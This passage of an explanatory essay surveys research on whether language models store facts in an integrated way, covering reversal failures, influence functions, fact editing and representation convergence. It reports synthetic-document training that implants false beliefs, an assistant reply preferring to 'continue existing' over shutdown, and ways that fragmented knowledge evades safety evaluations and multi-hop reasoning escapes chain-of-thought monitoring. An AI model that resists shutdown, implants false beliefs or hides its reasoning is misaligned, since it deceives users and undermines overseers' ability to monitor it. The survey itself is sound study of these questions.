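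Even the largest models changed their probabilities too little in response to evidence. With a slope of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by ten multiplies them by about three. Imran and colleagues could not fully explain this shortfall, but it was larger when the evidence was a sentence to which the models assigned a low probability. They tested only models without post-training and with no more than about 15 billion parameters, and they used the probability of a string of words as a stand-in for belief.

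An earlier study they cite, by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), found instead that GPT-4 was no more consistent with Bayes' theorem than GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 did better on other checks. The reversal failure may explain this, because Bayes' theorem links the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A. Imran and colleagues reply that their own test also uses both probabilities, so if that were the reason, their test should have shown no improvement either.

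They suspect the difference comes from the measure. Fluri and colleagues measured the size of the errors, and a model that makes more confident predictions can have larger errors even if its changes follow the right pattern. If the correct changes are 1, 2 and 3 and a model always makes half the correct change, its correlation is a perfect 1 but its errors are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Correlation therefore doesn't penalize a model for consistently underreacting to evidence, as all the models in the table do.

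## Evidence from inside models and from edited facts

A larger model could answer better because it stores each fact in one form that it uses for every relevant question, or because it has learned more separate ways to reach the same answers. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations by testing answers alone, so they have also estimated which training texts shape an answer, looked for internal features that several languages share, and altered one fact in a model to see whether connected facts change to match. Only a few of these studies compare models of different sizes.

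### Which training texts affect an answer

Influence functions estimate how a model's answer would change if its training data contained one more copy of a given text. Retraining the model for every text would cost far too much, so the method works from the finished weights. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied it to four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In essence, their score is

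influence = gᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ t

where t is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the training text more probable, and g is the direction that would make the answer more probable. The score is high if the two directions agree. The matrix G measures how much each movement would disturb the model's other predictions, so disruptive movements count for less. The constant λ keeps the estimate close to the finished weights.

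If a training text strongly influences an answer that it does not contain word for word, the text and the answer must depend on some of the same weights. Influence is therefore a rough test of whether they share weights, and Grosse and colleagues found that the kind of text that most influences answers changes with model size.

| Answer under study | An influential text, 810 million parameters | An influential text, 52 billion parameters |
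|---|---|---|
| The solution to a school problem about hair clips sold to friends | A court case about the clips that hold up an elevator | A worked calculation of how many friends people have on average |
| An AI assistant's reply that it would rather "continue existing" than be shut down | An article on a government with no right to "continue existing" | A science-fiction scene in which a computer learns that its crew must leave |
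| "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index" | An economics text that names the index | An economics text that names the index |

Grosse and colleagues chose these examples by hand and sometimes skipped the top-ranked text, but they report the same tendency across many questions. The texts that influence the smallest model often share only words with the question, while those that influence the largest model share the question's subject or method.

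The last row is the most relevant to factual knowledge. For simple factual questions, the 100 most influential texts often contained the required information at every model size, so these examples give little sign that larger models store such facts differently. The growing abstraction appears mainly in reasoning, programming and role-play.

A test across languages gives more direct evidence about storage. Grosse and colleagues took two English prompts, the shutdown question and a simple factual one about water, and found the ten English texts that most influenced each. They then translated the prompts into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of the same English texts. It was close to zero in the smallest model and grew with model size. An English text that makes a Korean answer more probable must adjust weights that both languages use, so larger models seem to share more of what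 they learn across languages. But the test used only two prompts with ten texts each, and only one of the prompts concerns a fact.

### The effect of word order

Larger models did not show the same sharing across word orders. The texts that most influenced the answer "George Washington" to a prompt about the first US president nearly always mentioned the office before the name, even in larger models, where the wording of these texts varied a good deal.

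Grosse and colleagues then wrote texts about an invented person, Zorald Pfaff, the first president of the Republic of Astrobia. Rewording a sentence preserved its influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply, to no more than that of a sentence that contained the name without the office. The remaining influence therefore came from the name alone.

Translation showed the same effect. In the 52-billion-parameter model, a passage of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin translation. Reversing each pair lowered the influence to 0.030, and the Mandarin alone had an influence of 0.020. If the Mandarin-only score is the baseline, reversing the order removed about 90% of the benefit of including the English. The pattern was similar at the other sizes.

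The one-matrix model in the theory section predicts this result, and Grosse and colleagues suggest a further reason that applies to deep networks. A model starts processing a name in its input in the lower layers, but it settles on a name it is about to write in the upper layers. These layers have separate weights, so learning to write "George Washington" after a description does little to help the model answer a question that starts from his name. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the influence on simple factual completions was concentrated in the upper layers, which fits this explanation, while the influence on questions that needed more abstract reasoning was concentrated in the middle layers.

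The method has serious limits. It describes small changes around the finished weights, so it would miss a reorganisation during training, such as the delayed generalisation in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Grosse and colleagues say that their models might still learn to generalise across word orders through such a reorganisation. They examined only part of each network and searched a fraction of the training text.

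Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They attribute this to errors in approximating the matrix, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the assumption that a change in weights implies a change in behavior. The last problem also applies to Grosse and colleagues' work, because a text can push the weights in a helpful direction without changing any answer. Berglund and colleagues found the same word-order failure in models' answers, so that result is more secure than the growth of sharing across languages, which needs separate support.

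### Features that several languages share

Some of that support comes from features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas. In a March 2025 article on tracing its models' internal steps, Anthropic described asking Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same features for smallness and for opposites became active and led to a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

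Anthropic found that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Among the comparisons by size, this is the most direct evidence that larger models represent ideas in a more unified way, but it covers only two models, and Anthropic does not publish their parameter counts. The larger model may also have seen more text in languages other than English.

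*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models trained with different proportions of English all developed representations shared across languages, even when no language dominated the training text. The mix of languages did affect the form of these representations. Changing a few language-specific features in the final layers was enough to switch the language of the output. The study did not compare models of different sizes.

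A shared feature shows that a model uses one representation of an idea, but the model may still store the facts about that idea more than once. For example, it could recognise Anne Redpath in English and Korean through the same feature and still have learned her place of death separately for each language. This could explain why models that match names across languages almost perfectly still give conflicting facts about the same entity.

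### One concept and many questions

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) is mainly relevant to how models access and use facts. It identifies directions in a model's internal state that, averaged over 1,000 texts, make the model more likely to say a particular word now or later. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at any moment, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the internal state. The paper compares them to a "global workspace", a neuroscience term for a small store of information that many brain processes can read.

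One experiment used prompts that asked for different facts about the same item, such as the capital, language and continent of France. The researchers replaced the "France" direction with the one for China, making the same change for each prompt. If the model used a single representation of the country for every question, it should then have given China's capital, language and continent. The swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, which covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. The swap worked best for countries and worst for numbers, possibly because the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token and represents numbers badly.

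A single representation can therefore sometimes be used in many kinds of recall. The same research suggests that models have more than one way to reach a fact. Simple one-step recall does not depend on the workspace, and Anthropic reports in its summary of the work that Claude could still recall simple facts when researchers prevented it from using the workspace. The two findings are compatible if the workspace can direct recall but a model also has a more automatic route. It is not yet known whether both routes lead to the same stored copy of a fact.

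An experiment on short passages shows how separate such routes can be. Researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and asked it to name a famous author who wrote in the same language. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace, its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish. It evidently also represented the language in a second form that the swap did not change. This is only an analogy for facts in the weights, because the information came from a passage the model had just read.

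The two-hop results do allow a comparison between models. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the unstated bridge entity is a spider. Swapping it for an ant changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 factual prompts, such swaps redirected the answer as follows:

| Model | Swaps that produced the expected new answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
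| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% |

The swaps also took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the final answer, so the model seems to have found the bridge entity and then used it. This is better evidence of combining facts than a correct answer alone, which might come from a shortcut.

The figures are weak evidence of a trend with size. The gap between Haiku and the other two models is only eight prompts if each prompt was counted once, and there is no gain from Sonnet to Opus. The percentages measure how well an intervention works, not how many two-hop questions a model can answer. A higher figure might mean that larger models pass more of their reasoning through the bridge entity, or only that the method fits their internal states better.

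### Changing one fact

Researchers have made edits like the imagined one that moved Oasis's first gig to a different club. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark built from several thousand changes to facts from Wikidata, such as Lionel Messi's team. It tests whether connected facts, such as the league he plays in, change too. The benchmark counts an edit only if the model states the new fact afterwards, and it uses only test questions the model could answer before the edit.

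The table shows the six tests for an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The scores come from *SUIT* (2025), which introduced an editing method of that name and compared it with two others on 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects.

| Test | Expected result of the edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | 19% | 21% | 26% |
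| New fact as the first step | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 26% | 48% | 50% |
| New fact as the second step | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Other names | The edit also holds for "Prince Rogers Nelson" | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Other answers to the same question | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 7% | 100% | 100% |
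| Unrelated facts | Prince's mother is unchanged | 22% | 60% | 50% |

The logical consequence example is a reversal, and the next two rows are two-hop questions. Newer editing methods still do badly on all three, though they handle alternative names without error. On its face, this suggests that models store facts separately from their consequences.

Several features of the benchmark weaken that inference. The zeros may rest on very few questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which used the same 100-edit design, found that only 18 to 99 edits counted towards a score, depending on the model and method, and warned against comparing scores that cover different edits. A comparison of logical consequences on shared edits covered only eight or nine edits. Copying can also raise the scores. *PropMEND* (2025) reports that in 31.9% of the questions about consequences,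 the answer appears word for word in the edit, so a model could answer by repeating it.

Results also depend on the editing method. MEMIT scored 13% on alternative names and AlphaEdit 100%, a difference that reflects the methods more than how models store facts. Cohen and colleagues found further signs of damage when they classified 200 failures for each of several models. If a consequence were stored separately and the edit missed it, the model should still give the old answer. After edits with ROME, which changes the weights of particular layers, models did so in only 20% to 27% of failures. In the rest, they declined to answer or produced something unrelated. Most failures therefore look like side effects of the edit, and perhaps a quarter are the kind we would expect from separate storage.

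### Editing results by model size

Cohen and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, though the models are now old. Average accuracy after ROME edits rose with size across six models, from a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion. They also tried stating the new fact in the prompt, in the form "Imagine that ...", instead of editing the weights. The table gives the average over the six tests for randomly chosen facts.

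| Model | Parameters | Weights edited with ROME | New fact in the prompt | Test questions the model could answer before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 48.8% | – | 34% |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 48.7% | 82.5% | 49% |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 58.3% | 81.0% | 46% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | – | 90.3% | 74% |

Edits to the largest open model spread further than edits to the smaller ones, but the three models have different developers and training data. When the fact was given in the prompt, a model with 20 billion parameters did no better than one with 7 billion. GPT-3 had the highest average and was tested on many more questions, presumably including harder ones. On logical consequences alone, it scored slightly below LLaMA, partly because it declined to answer more often. Cohen and colleagues conclude that larger models alone may not fix the weaknesses of editing. *SUIT*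 does not compare model sizes in its ripple results, so they don't show whether its newer methods follow a similar trend.

GPT-J handled edits about popular subjects much worse than edits to random facts, although it had probably seen more text about the popular subjects. After ROME edits, it drew the logical consequences of 54% of changes to random facts and 5.5% of changes to facts about popular subjects. The popular subjects had about 115 facts each in Wikidata, compared with 13 for the random ones, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that an edit with more consequences is harder to carry through. Another possibility is that ordinary text states the relations of famous people so often, and in so many forms, that models memorise each one separately. If so, more training text could make a model's answers more consistent but its knowledge harder to change by editing one place.

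### Implanting a fact through documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning imitates ordinary training more closely than editing a few weights does. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that take a false claim for granted, and researchers train the target model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with AlphaEdit and with prompts that assert the claim. They implanted 24 false claims into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each.

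One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues tested how far it spread by giving the model tasks that never mentioned the claim:

- writing software for a smart oven
- describing the safety rules for a commercial bakery
- estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out

Another language model judged whether each response matched the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses. Documents and prompts both led the model to apply all but the most absurd claims in such tasks. AlphaEdit did not, even with many more rewritten versions of each claim. The false beliefs also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although every document was in English.

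These results show that knowledge in a large model's weights can spread well beyond the sentence that states it, which the failures of weight editing seemed to rule out. But the variety of the training documents was a main reason the claims spread. Each set of documents started from a detailed account of a world in which the claim was true, including some of its implications, and covered many subjects and formats. The claims spread less when Slocum and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of that account instead.

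The model may therefore have learned some consequences directly from the documents. Success on these could come from a single stored fact or from thousands of separate traces that the documents changed one by one. But some inferences were too remote to have come easily from the documents. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

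The same model used the implanted inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted claims contradicting basic knowledge were fragile in this way, while plausible ones usually survived direct challenges, including four rounds of argument with another model. For the most plausible claims, a linear classifier could not distinguish Llama 3.1 8B's internal states for the false claims from its states for true ones. Linear classifiers can find only simple differences, a limitation that also applies to Coda-Forno and colleagues' probes of forward and reverse facts.

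Models readily apply a fact given in the prompt to related questions, but they hold it less firmly than a fact learned in training. Slocum and colleagues found that models prompted to accept a claim often gave it up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combines prompting with training: it trains a model on documents conditioned on a list of facts in the prompt, so that the model learns to treat whatever the list contains as true. This worked better than prompting a model without this training, but the model still gave up these beliefs under pushback more readily than beliefs from ordinary document training.

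Slocum and colleagues compared model sizes by implanting six false claims into Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. When asked about the claims directly, models of all sizes gave the false version almost every time. Larger models chose the false version more often on multiple-choice questions and when shown a true and a false account side by side. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, too, the largest model took up the claims most strongly. The researchers think larger models learn more from a limited amount of fine-tuning. These tests cover only the claims themselves. The researchers do not report a trend by size for the oven software, the safety rules or the maintenance budget, so it is unknown whether an implanted fact spreads further in a larger model.

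## What the trends imply for forecasts of unified world models

Interest in reversal failures and two-hop questions comes partly from the larger claim that training on enough data will give AI systems one coherent model of the world. People mean at least two things by this. Some expect different systems to end up representing the world in the same way. Others expect that a system that predicts text well enough will understand whatever produced the text. Neither group claims that a model will store each fact once and recall it from any direction, so the evidence on integrated knowledge tests both forecasts only indirectly.

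### Representing the world alike

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality", and that scale drives the convergence. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of one world, and a large enough model can recover that world from either.

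A representation is the vector of numbers that a network computes from an input. Huh and colleagues compared pairs of networks by listing the inputs that each network places closest to a given one, then measuring the fraction of entries the two lists shared. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to one another. The researchers also gave language models the captions of Wikipedia images and gave image models the images themselves. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions matched the image models' arrangement of the images. But the scores reached only 0.16 out of 1, so two lists of ten entries would share fewer than two on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or real disagreement.

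Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence with scale. First, every extra task rules out some of the representations a network could use, so few remain for a network that performs many tasks. Second, a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation. Third, networks tend to find simple solutions, and they believe this tendency grows with size. The third reason resembles the argument that compression favors integrated storage, and it meets the same objection, that a large network also has more room to memorize.

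Huh and colleagues also worked out what the shared representation would contain in an idealised world. Their proof covers networks that learn which things occur near each other. Such a network places two things, a and b, so that the similarity of their vectors equals, up to a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Pointwise mutual information compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance. If text and images both preserve everything about the underlying events, this quantity is the same for both, and networks that learn from either one converge.

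Suppose Oasis turns up in one passage in 1,000, the Boardwalk in one in 10,000, and the two together in one in 100,000. The Boardwalk appears in 1% of passages about Oasis, and Oasis in 10% of passages about the Boardwalk, but each is 100 times as common in passages about the other as in passages overall. This similarity is the same in both directions, so a network that learned only the similarity would show no reversal failure. It would also have learned very little about the band: that Oasis and the Boardwalk are associated, but not that Oasis played its first gig there. Next-token prediction does teach such relations, but in the order the text states them. Convergence of the kind Huh and colleagues proved would therefore leave most of the question about factual knowledge unanswered.

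### Prediction as understanding

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the other forecast in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to ...". He argued that a model can compress the statistics of text only by learning what in the world creates them, including people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. When Patel suggested that a model trained to imitate people could at most match them, Sutskever replied that a good enough predictor could work out what an imaginary person with far greater insight would do.

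Sutskever did not say how much scale "well enough" requires. The main objection is that a model can also improve its predictions by memorising, and that next-token prediction never rewards it for recalling a fact in reverse if the text doesn't state it that way. A defender of Sutskever could answer that a model's memory is finite and that a large enough body of text states most things in many forms. The evidence on recall supports this answer for well-documented facts but much less for obscure ones, which may appear in only one form however large the model is.

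Sutskever also, in effect, distinguished access from use. He told Patel that models were bad at multi-step reasoning when they could not "think out loud" and quite good when they could. He expected better models and special training to improve this, and models have since become much better at answering two-hop questions directly.

### How far representations really converge

Some of the convergence that Huh and colleagues describe may be an artefact of size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that common similarity measures give positive scores even to unrelated networks. One such measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange a whole set of inputs. For random, unrelated vectors with *d* components, compared on *n* inputs, their analysis implies a CKA score of roughly

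(*d*/*n*) / (1 + *d*/*n*)

With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated sets of random vectors have a similarity score of about 0.09 if the vectors have 100 components and 0.8 if they have 4,000. Real networks use their components less evenly, so the effect on them is probably smaller, but wider networks will still tend to look more alike even if they have nothing in common. Depth has a similar effect, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and more layers mean a greater chance of a high score by luck.

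Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one network many times, so that the captions no longer matched the images. A score counted only if it exceeded what the shuffled data usually produced. After this correction, the convergence on whole-set measures largely disappeared. Agreement about which inputs are close neighbors remained, but agreement about how close they are did not. The neighbor score that Huh and colleagues used has a chance level of only *k*/(*n* − 1) for lists of *k* neighbors among *n* inputs, whatever the width of the network. For ten neighbors among 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.01.

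Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, found that language models agree less about the distances between close sentences than about distances overall. They compared the distances that 16 models assign to pairs of sentences from the web. The correlation between two models averaged about 0.53 over all pairs, but only about 0.10 over pairs in which one sentence was among the nearest 0.5% to the other. This is compatible with the result of Gröger and colleagues, who asked which kind of agreement grows as models improve, while Wu and Khosla asked how much agreement there is at each distance. Agreement about neighbors can grow from a low starting point. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute such differences to each measure having its own criterion for when two representations match.

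The low figure for close neighbors matters more for factual knowledge, because most facts depend on distinctions within a topic. Two models may agree that a sentence about a rock band differs from one about tax law, yet disagree about which of two sentences on the Manchester music scene is closer to a third.

Training may not be the main source of the broad agreement. *Convergence Without Understanding*, a 2026 study of models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, found an average CKA of 0.864 for untrained networks with random weights, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, and attributes much of the similarity to the shared architecture. The trained models represented their inputs similarly but reasoned about them differently. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that similarity scores cannot show whether two networks respond to the same things or to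 different things that happen to occur together, because the networks could arrange their inputs the same way in either case.

Even complete agreement between models would not show that each model's knowledge is integrated. Two models trained on the same text by next-token prediction could easily have the same reversal failures.

### Good answers from disordered internals

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption that better performance must come from better representations. They suspect that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network handles one idea through several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if changing one idea also disturbs unrelated ones. They compare such representations to software full of copied and slightly altered code,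 rather than functions defined once and reused.

Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from small networks that draw pictures by taking a pixel's position and outputting its color. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing which ones to develop. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network of the same design by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical. Plots of every neuron's response at every pixel show that left-right symmetry appears in an early layer of the Picbreeder network and persists, but appears only at the output of the trained network, as if it had learned the skull's two halves separately. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while similar changes to the trained network produced meaningless distortions.

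Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning explains much of the difference. The ancestors of the Picbreeder skull image became symmetrical long before they looked like a face, so the later features built on the symmetry. A language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, and may learn a separate, rough arithmetic for use in calculus before its general arithmetic is good enough to reuse.

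Kumar and colleagues give few examples from language models. In one, GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 answered correctly whatever the objects were. Kumar and colleagues concede that such signs of fractured representation fade as models grow, and that more data might eventually unify the representation. They do not know whether GPT-4 has one procedure for adding or merely covers more cases. They still worry about the frontiers of knowledge, where there will always be little data.

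The best argument against generalizing from the skull network to language models is that the network learned only one picture, so its training put very little pressure on it to learn the symmetry. A language model is trained on each idea in many contexts. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on two, four or eight skulls to see whether it starts to represent what they have in common in a shared way, but they had not done so. Anthropic's finding that its larger model shared more features between languages also suggests that representations can become more unified with size, though it does not rule out duplicated facts.

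Kumar and colleagues also answer the argument from compression by noting that the shortest description of a skull need not contain a separate control for the jaw. By the same reasoning, a language model could store each fact only once, but in a form where changing one fact always disturbs others. The skull experiment cannot show how common this is in language models, but it does show that networks with very different internals can produce identical outputs. Improvement in a model's answers therefore cannot by itself establish that its storage is integrated.

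### Better recall or more scale

Calderon and colleagues expect further gains from better access to stored knowledge, because the strongest models encode more facts than they can recall. They recommend larger models or wider training text for facts that a model has not encoded, and changes to post-training or more thinking for facts that it has encoded but cannot recall. On their test, leading models mostly need the second remedy.

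*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) gives a reason to expect more from scale. Across 38 models, recall quality for scholarly references followed an S-shaped curve that depends on the number of parameters and on how well the training data cover the topic. At the bottom of the curve, models fabricate references from a template. Recall improves steadily in the middle and levels off at the top. Larger models would then keep improving on obscure topics after they had stopped improving on famous ones. The curve is only a rough guide, since it explained about 60% of the variation among the 16 models used to fit it. But it is consistent with encoding being nearly complete for the openings of Wikipedia articles and possibly far from complete elsewhere.

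The two positions overlap more than they seem to. Recall of encoded facts also improved with size in the Gemma 3 family, and changes to post-training can improve recall without making the model larger. The evidence supports Calderon and colleagues on well-known facts in today's strongest models, but it doesn't show that scale has stopped helping.

Sutskever has also become more cautious about scale. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply. He expected a hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform everything. His earlier claim that perfect prediction would require understanding could still be true, but these remarks lower the estimate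 of how close more pretraining will bring a model to that point. He made them before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, but if Subramani is right about Astra's looped design, its advance on two-hop questions came from the kind of research Sutskever recommended.

### A forecast with an outcome

In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that future language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written reasoning. He turned the prediction into two questions about what models could do by 2026. The easier one was whether they could add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). The harder one was whether they could name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead).

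*Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*, a market on Manifold, where people bet on forecasts, set the rules for the easier question. The model had to be recognisable as a transformer, with only changes that more computing power or data could roughly replace. It could not write out intermediate steps, and neither its training nor its prompt could include a set of similar fact-combining examples. At one point the bets implied a 49% chance of success.

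Greenblatt put both questions to recent models:

| Model | Sum (easier question) | Element (harder question) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Always right, if given worked examples or a repeated question | 0 of 128 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 128 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 128 of 128 | About 80% with padding, 20% without |

He concluded that Gao's prediction was wrong and that both questions should resolve to yes. The worked examples in some of his prompts probably broke the rules, but he also found prompts for Gemini that followed the rules more closely and still succeeded.

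The harder question is more informative because a model must calculate 82 before it can look up lead. Both Claude models failed it every time. Gemini's 80% overstates its general ability, because it scored only 36% on Greenblatt's larger set of similar questions. Greenblatt thought Gao's question was easier than most because the number of faces on a cube is small and familiar.

Gao's rule about minor changes was meant to isolate the effect of scale. Gemini 3 Pro's success refutes the forecast, but Google has not published enough about the model to show how much of that success came from scale. The result is a reason not to assume that current failures are permanent. But it supports only a modest forecast in the other direction, since the same models still scored near chance on four-hop questions.

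### Limits of extrapolation

A gap between two scores can widen and then close without a model's knowledge becoming more integrated. Suppose recall follows an S-shaped curve, as in *Predictable Confabulations*, and the odds of answering a forward question correctly are always 1.6 times the odds for its reverse. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in model size multiplies both odds by about 7.4.

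| Relative size | Forward | Reverse | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 12% | 8% | 4 |
| 100 | 50% | 38% | 12 |
| 1,000 | 88% | 82% | 6 |
| 10,000 | 98% | 97% | 1 |

Reverse questions have the same handicap in every model, but someone who had only the first three models would forecast that the reversal failure will worsen, and someone who had only the last three would forecast that it will disappear.

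For real models, the forecast depends on whether the reversal gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio of odds. In the Gemma 3 family, the gap fell from 19.3 to 9.8 points between 1 and 27 billion parameters. If it kept falling by the same number of points with each doubling in size, it would reach zero at about 800 billion. But the ratio of forward to reverse odds fell from 2.9 in the smallest model to 2.0 in the next and 1.6 in the two largest, and it is 1.7 for GPT-5 and 1.5 for Gemini 3 Pro. By this measure, reverse recall gained considerably on forward recall among the small models and then stopped gaining. Neither measure is the single correct one, and four models from one family are not enough evidence to choose between them.

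Saturated tests are a further problem because once a model answers nearly every question correctly, its score cannot show whether it has improved, and the few remaining errors may come from faulty questions. WikiProfile can no longer distinguish the strongest models by what they encode, and GPT-6 Astra did so well on tasks without written reasoning that researchers had to add imaginary harder tasks to estimate its limit. Switching to a harder test restarts the trend from a different baseline.

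Forecasters also have to assume that the causes of past gains will continue, although developers seldom disclose them. A trend that came from a growing supply of text could end when the supply does. If a looped design explains Astra's advance, the gain may be a one-time improvement rather than part of a steady rise. Extrapolation is therefore safest over short periods and for overall accuracy, and least safe for claims about how models store facts, which researchers have hardly measured across model sizes.

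### Integrated use without integrated storage

Language models seem able to use facts in an integrated way without storing them that way, and for questions about well-known facts they largely do. The models that learned invented facts in both directions appeared to store each fact twice, much as an ordinary phone book and a reverse one repeat the same information so that people can look up either a name or a number. Thinking also lets a model work around much of what it cannot recall or combine directly.

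The forecast that future systems will behave as if they had a single model of the world is much easier to defend than the forecast that they will actually have one. The difference matters most for systems that keep learning, because it appears when a fact changes. Suppose a model holds a fact in five separate entries and an update reaches each one independently with a probability of 80%. All five will then be correct only about a third of the time. Thinking before answering may reveal the conflict, but the model still has to choose which entry to use.

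Recent results on AI research ability do not measure factual integration. AI systems solved a series of open mathematical problems in 2026, which counts against a strong reading of Kumar and colleagues' worry that fractured representations would cripple models at the frontiers of knowledge. In November 2026, however, the research group Epoch AI found that models rely on existing ideas in research tasks, which is closer to what Kumar and colleagues would expect. Solving mathematical problems does not require a model to combine stored facts silently, because it can write out every step of a proof. Models that reuse old ideas in research may lack originality or judgement even if they can recall every relevant fact from any direction.

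### Consequences for safety

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it knows dangerous things, such as a step in making a weapon. If knowledge is fragmented, the result depends on how they ask. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded Wikipedia facts when asked forwards and 74% when asked in reverse, but about 92% in at least one direction. If dangerous facts behaved the same way, an evaluator would miss about a quarter of the encoded facts by asking only in reverse, and about 8% by asking in both directions. Letting the model think would recover much of the remainder, and a prompt that resembles the original document might too. Someone who wants to misuse the model needs only one format that works, so a test meant to rule out dangerous knowledge should vary the direction, wording and language of its questions and let the model think.

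Fragmentation can also make a model look more reliable than it is. When asked, a model might correctly state that one company owns another and that the owner is under sanctions, but it may fail to connect these facts if it processes a payment to the subsidiary without reasoning first. Testing each fact separately would not reveal this failure.

Developers may also want to correct a fact or delete it, for example because it is private or hazardous. If a model stores the forward and reverse versions separately, deleting one may leave the other intact, and a test that uses the same format as the deletion would miss this. Edits to a fact have failed to change what the model says about its consequences, which is a reason to take this risk seriously, although many of those failures came from the editing methods. If facts are entangled, a deletion could also damage unrelated knowledge. Slocum and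 colleagues implanted false claims through thousands of varied documents, and those claims spread much further than direct edits, so developers may be able to make corrections spread by stating them in many forms. It is less clear how they could do the same for deletions, since a document that states a fact in order to remove it also teaches it.

Fragmented knowledge has one safety advantage. If a model has to write down the intermediate steps of a plan, people or other models can read them and intervene. A model that can combine facts without writing out the steps weakens this safeguard. Progress on direct two-hop questions therefore makes a model's knowledge more useful but its use harder to monitor. GPT-6 Astra's estimated ability to combine four or five facts this way suggests that developers can no longer rely on models needing to write out the steps.
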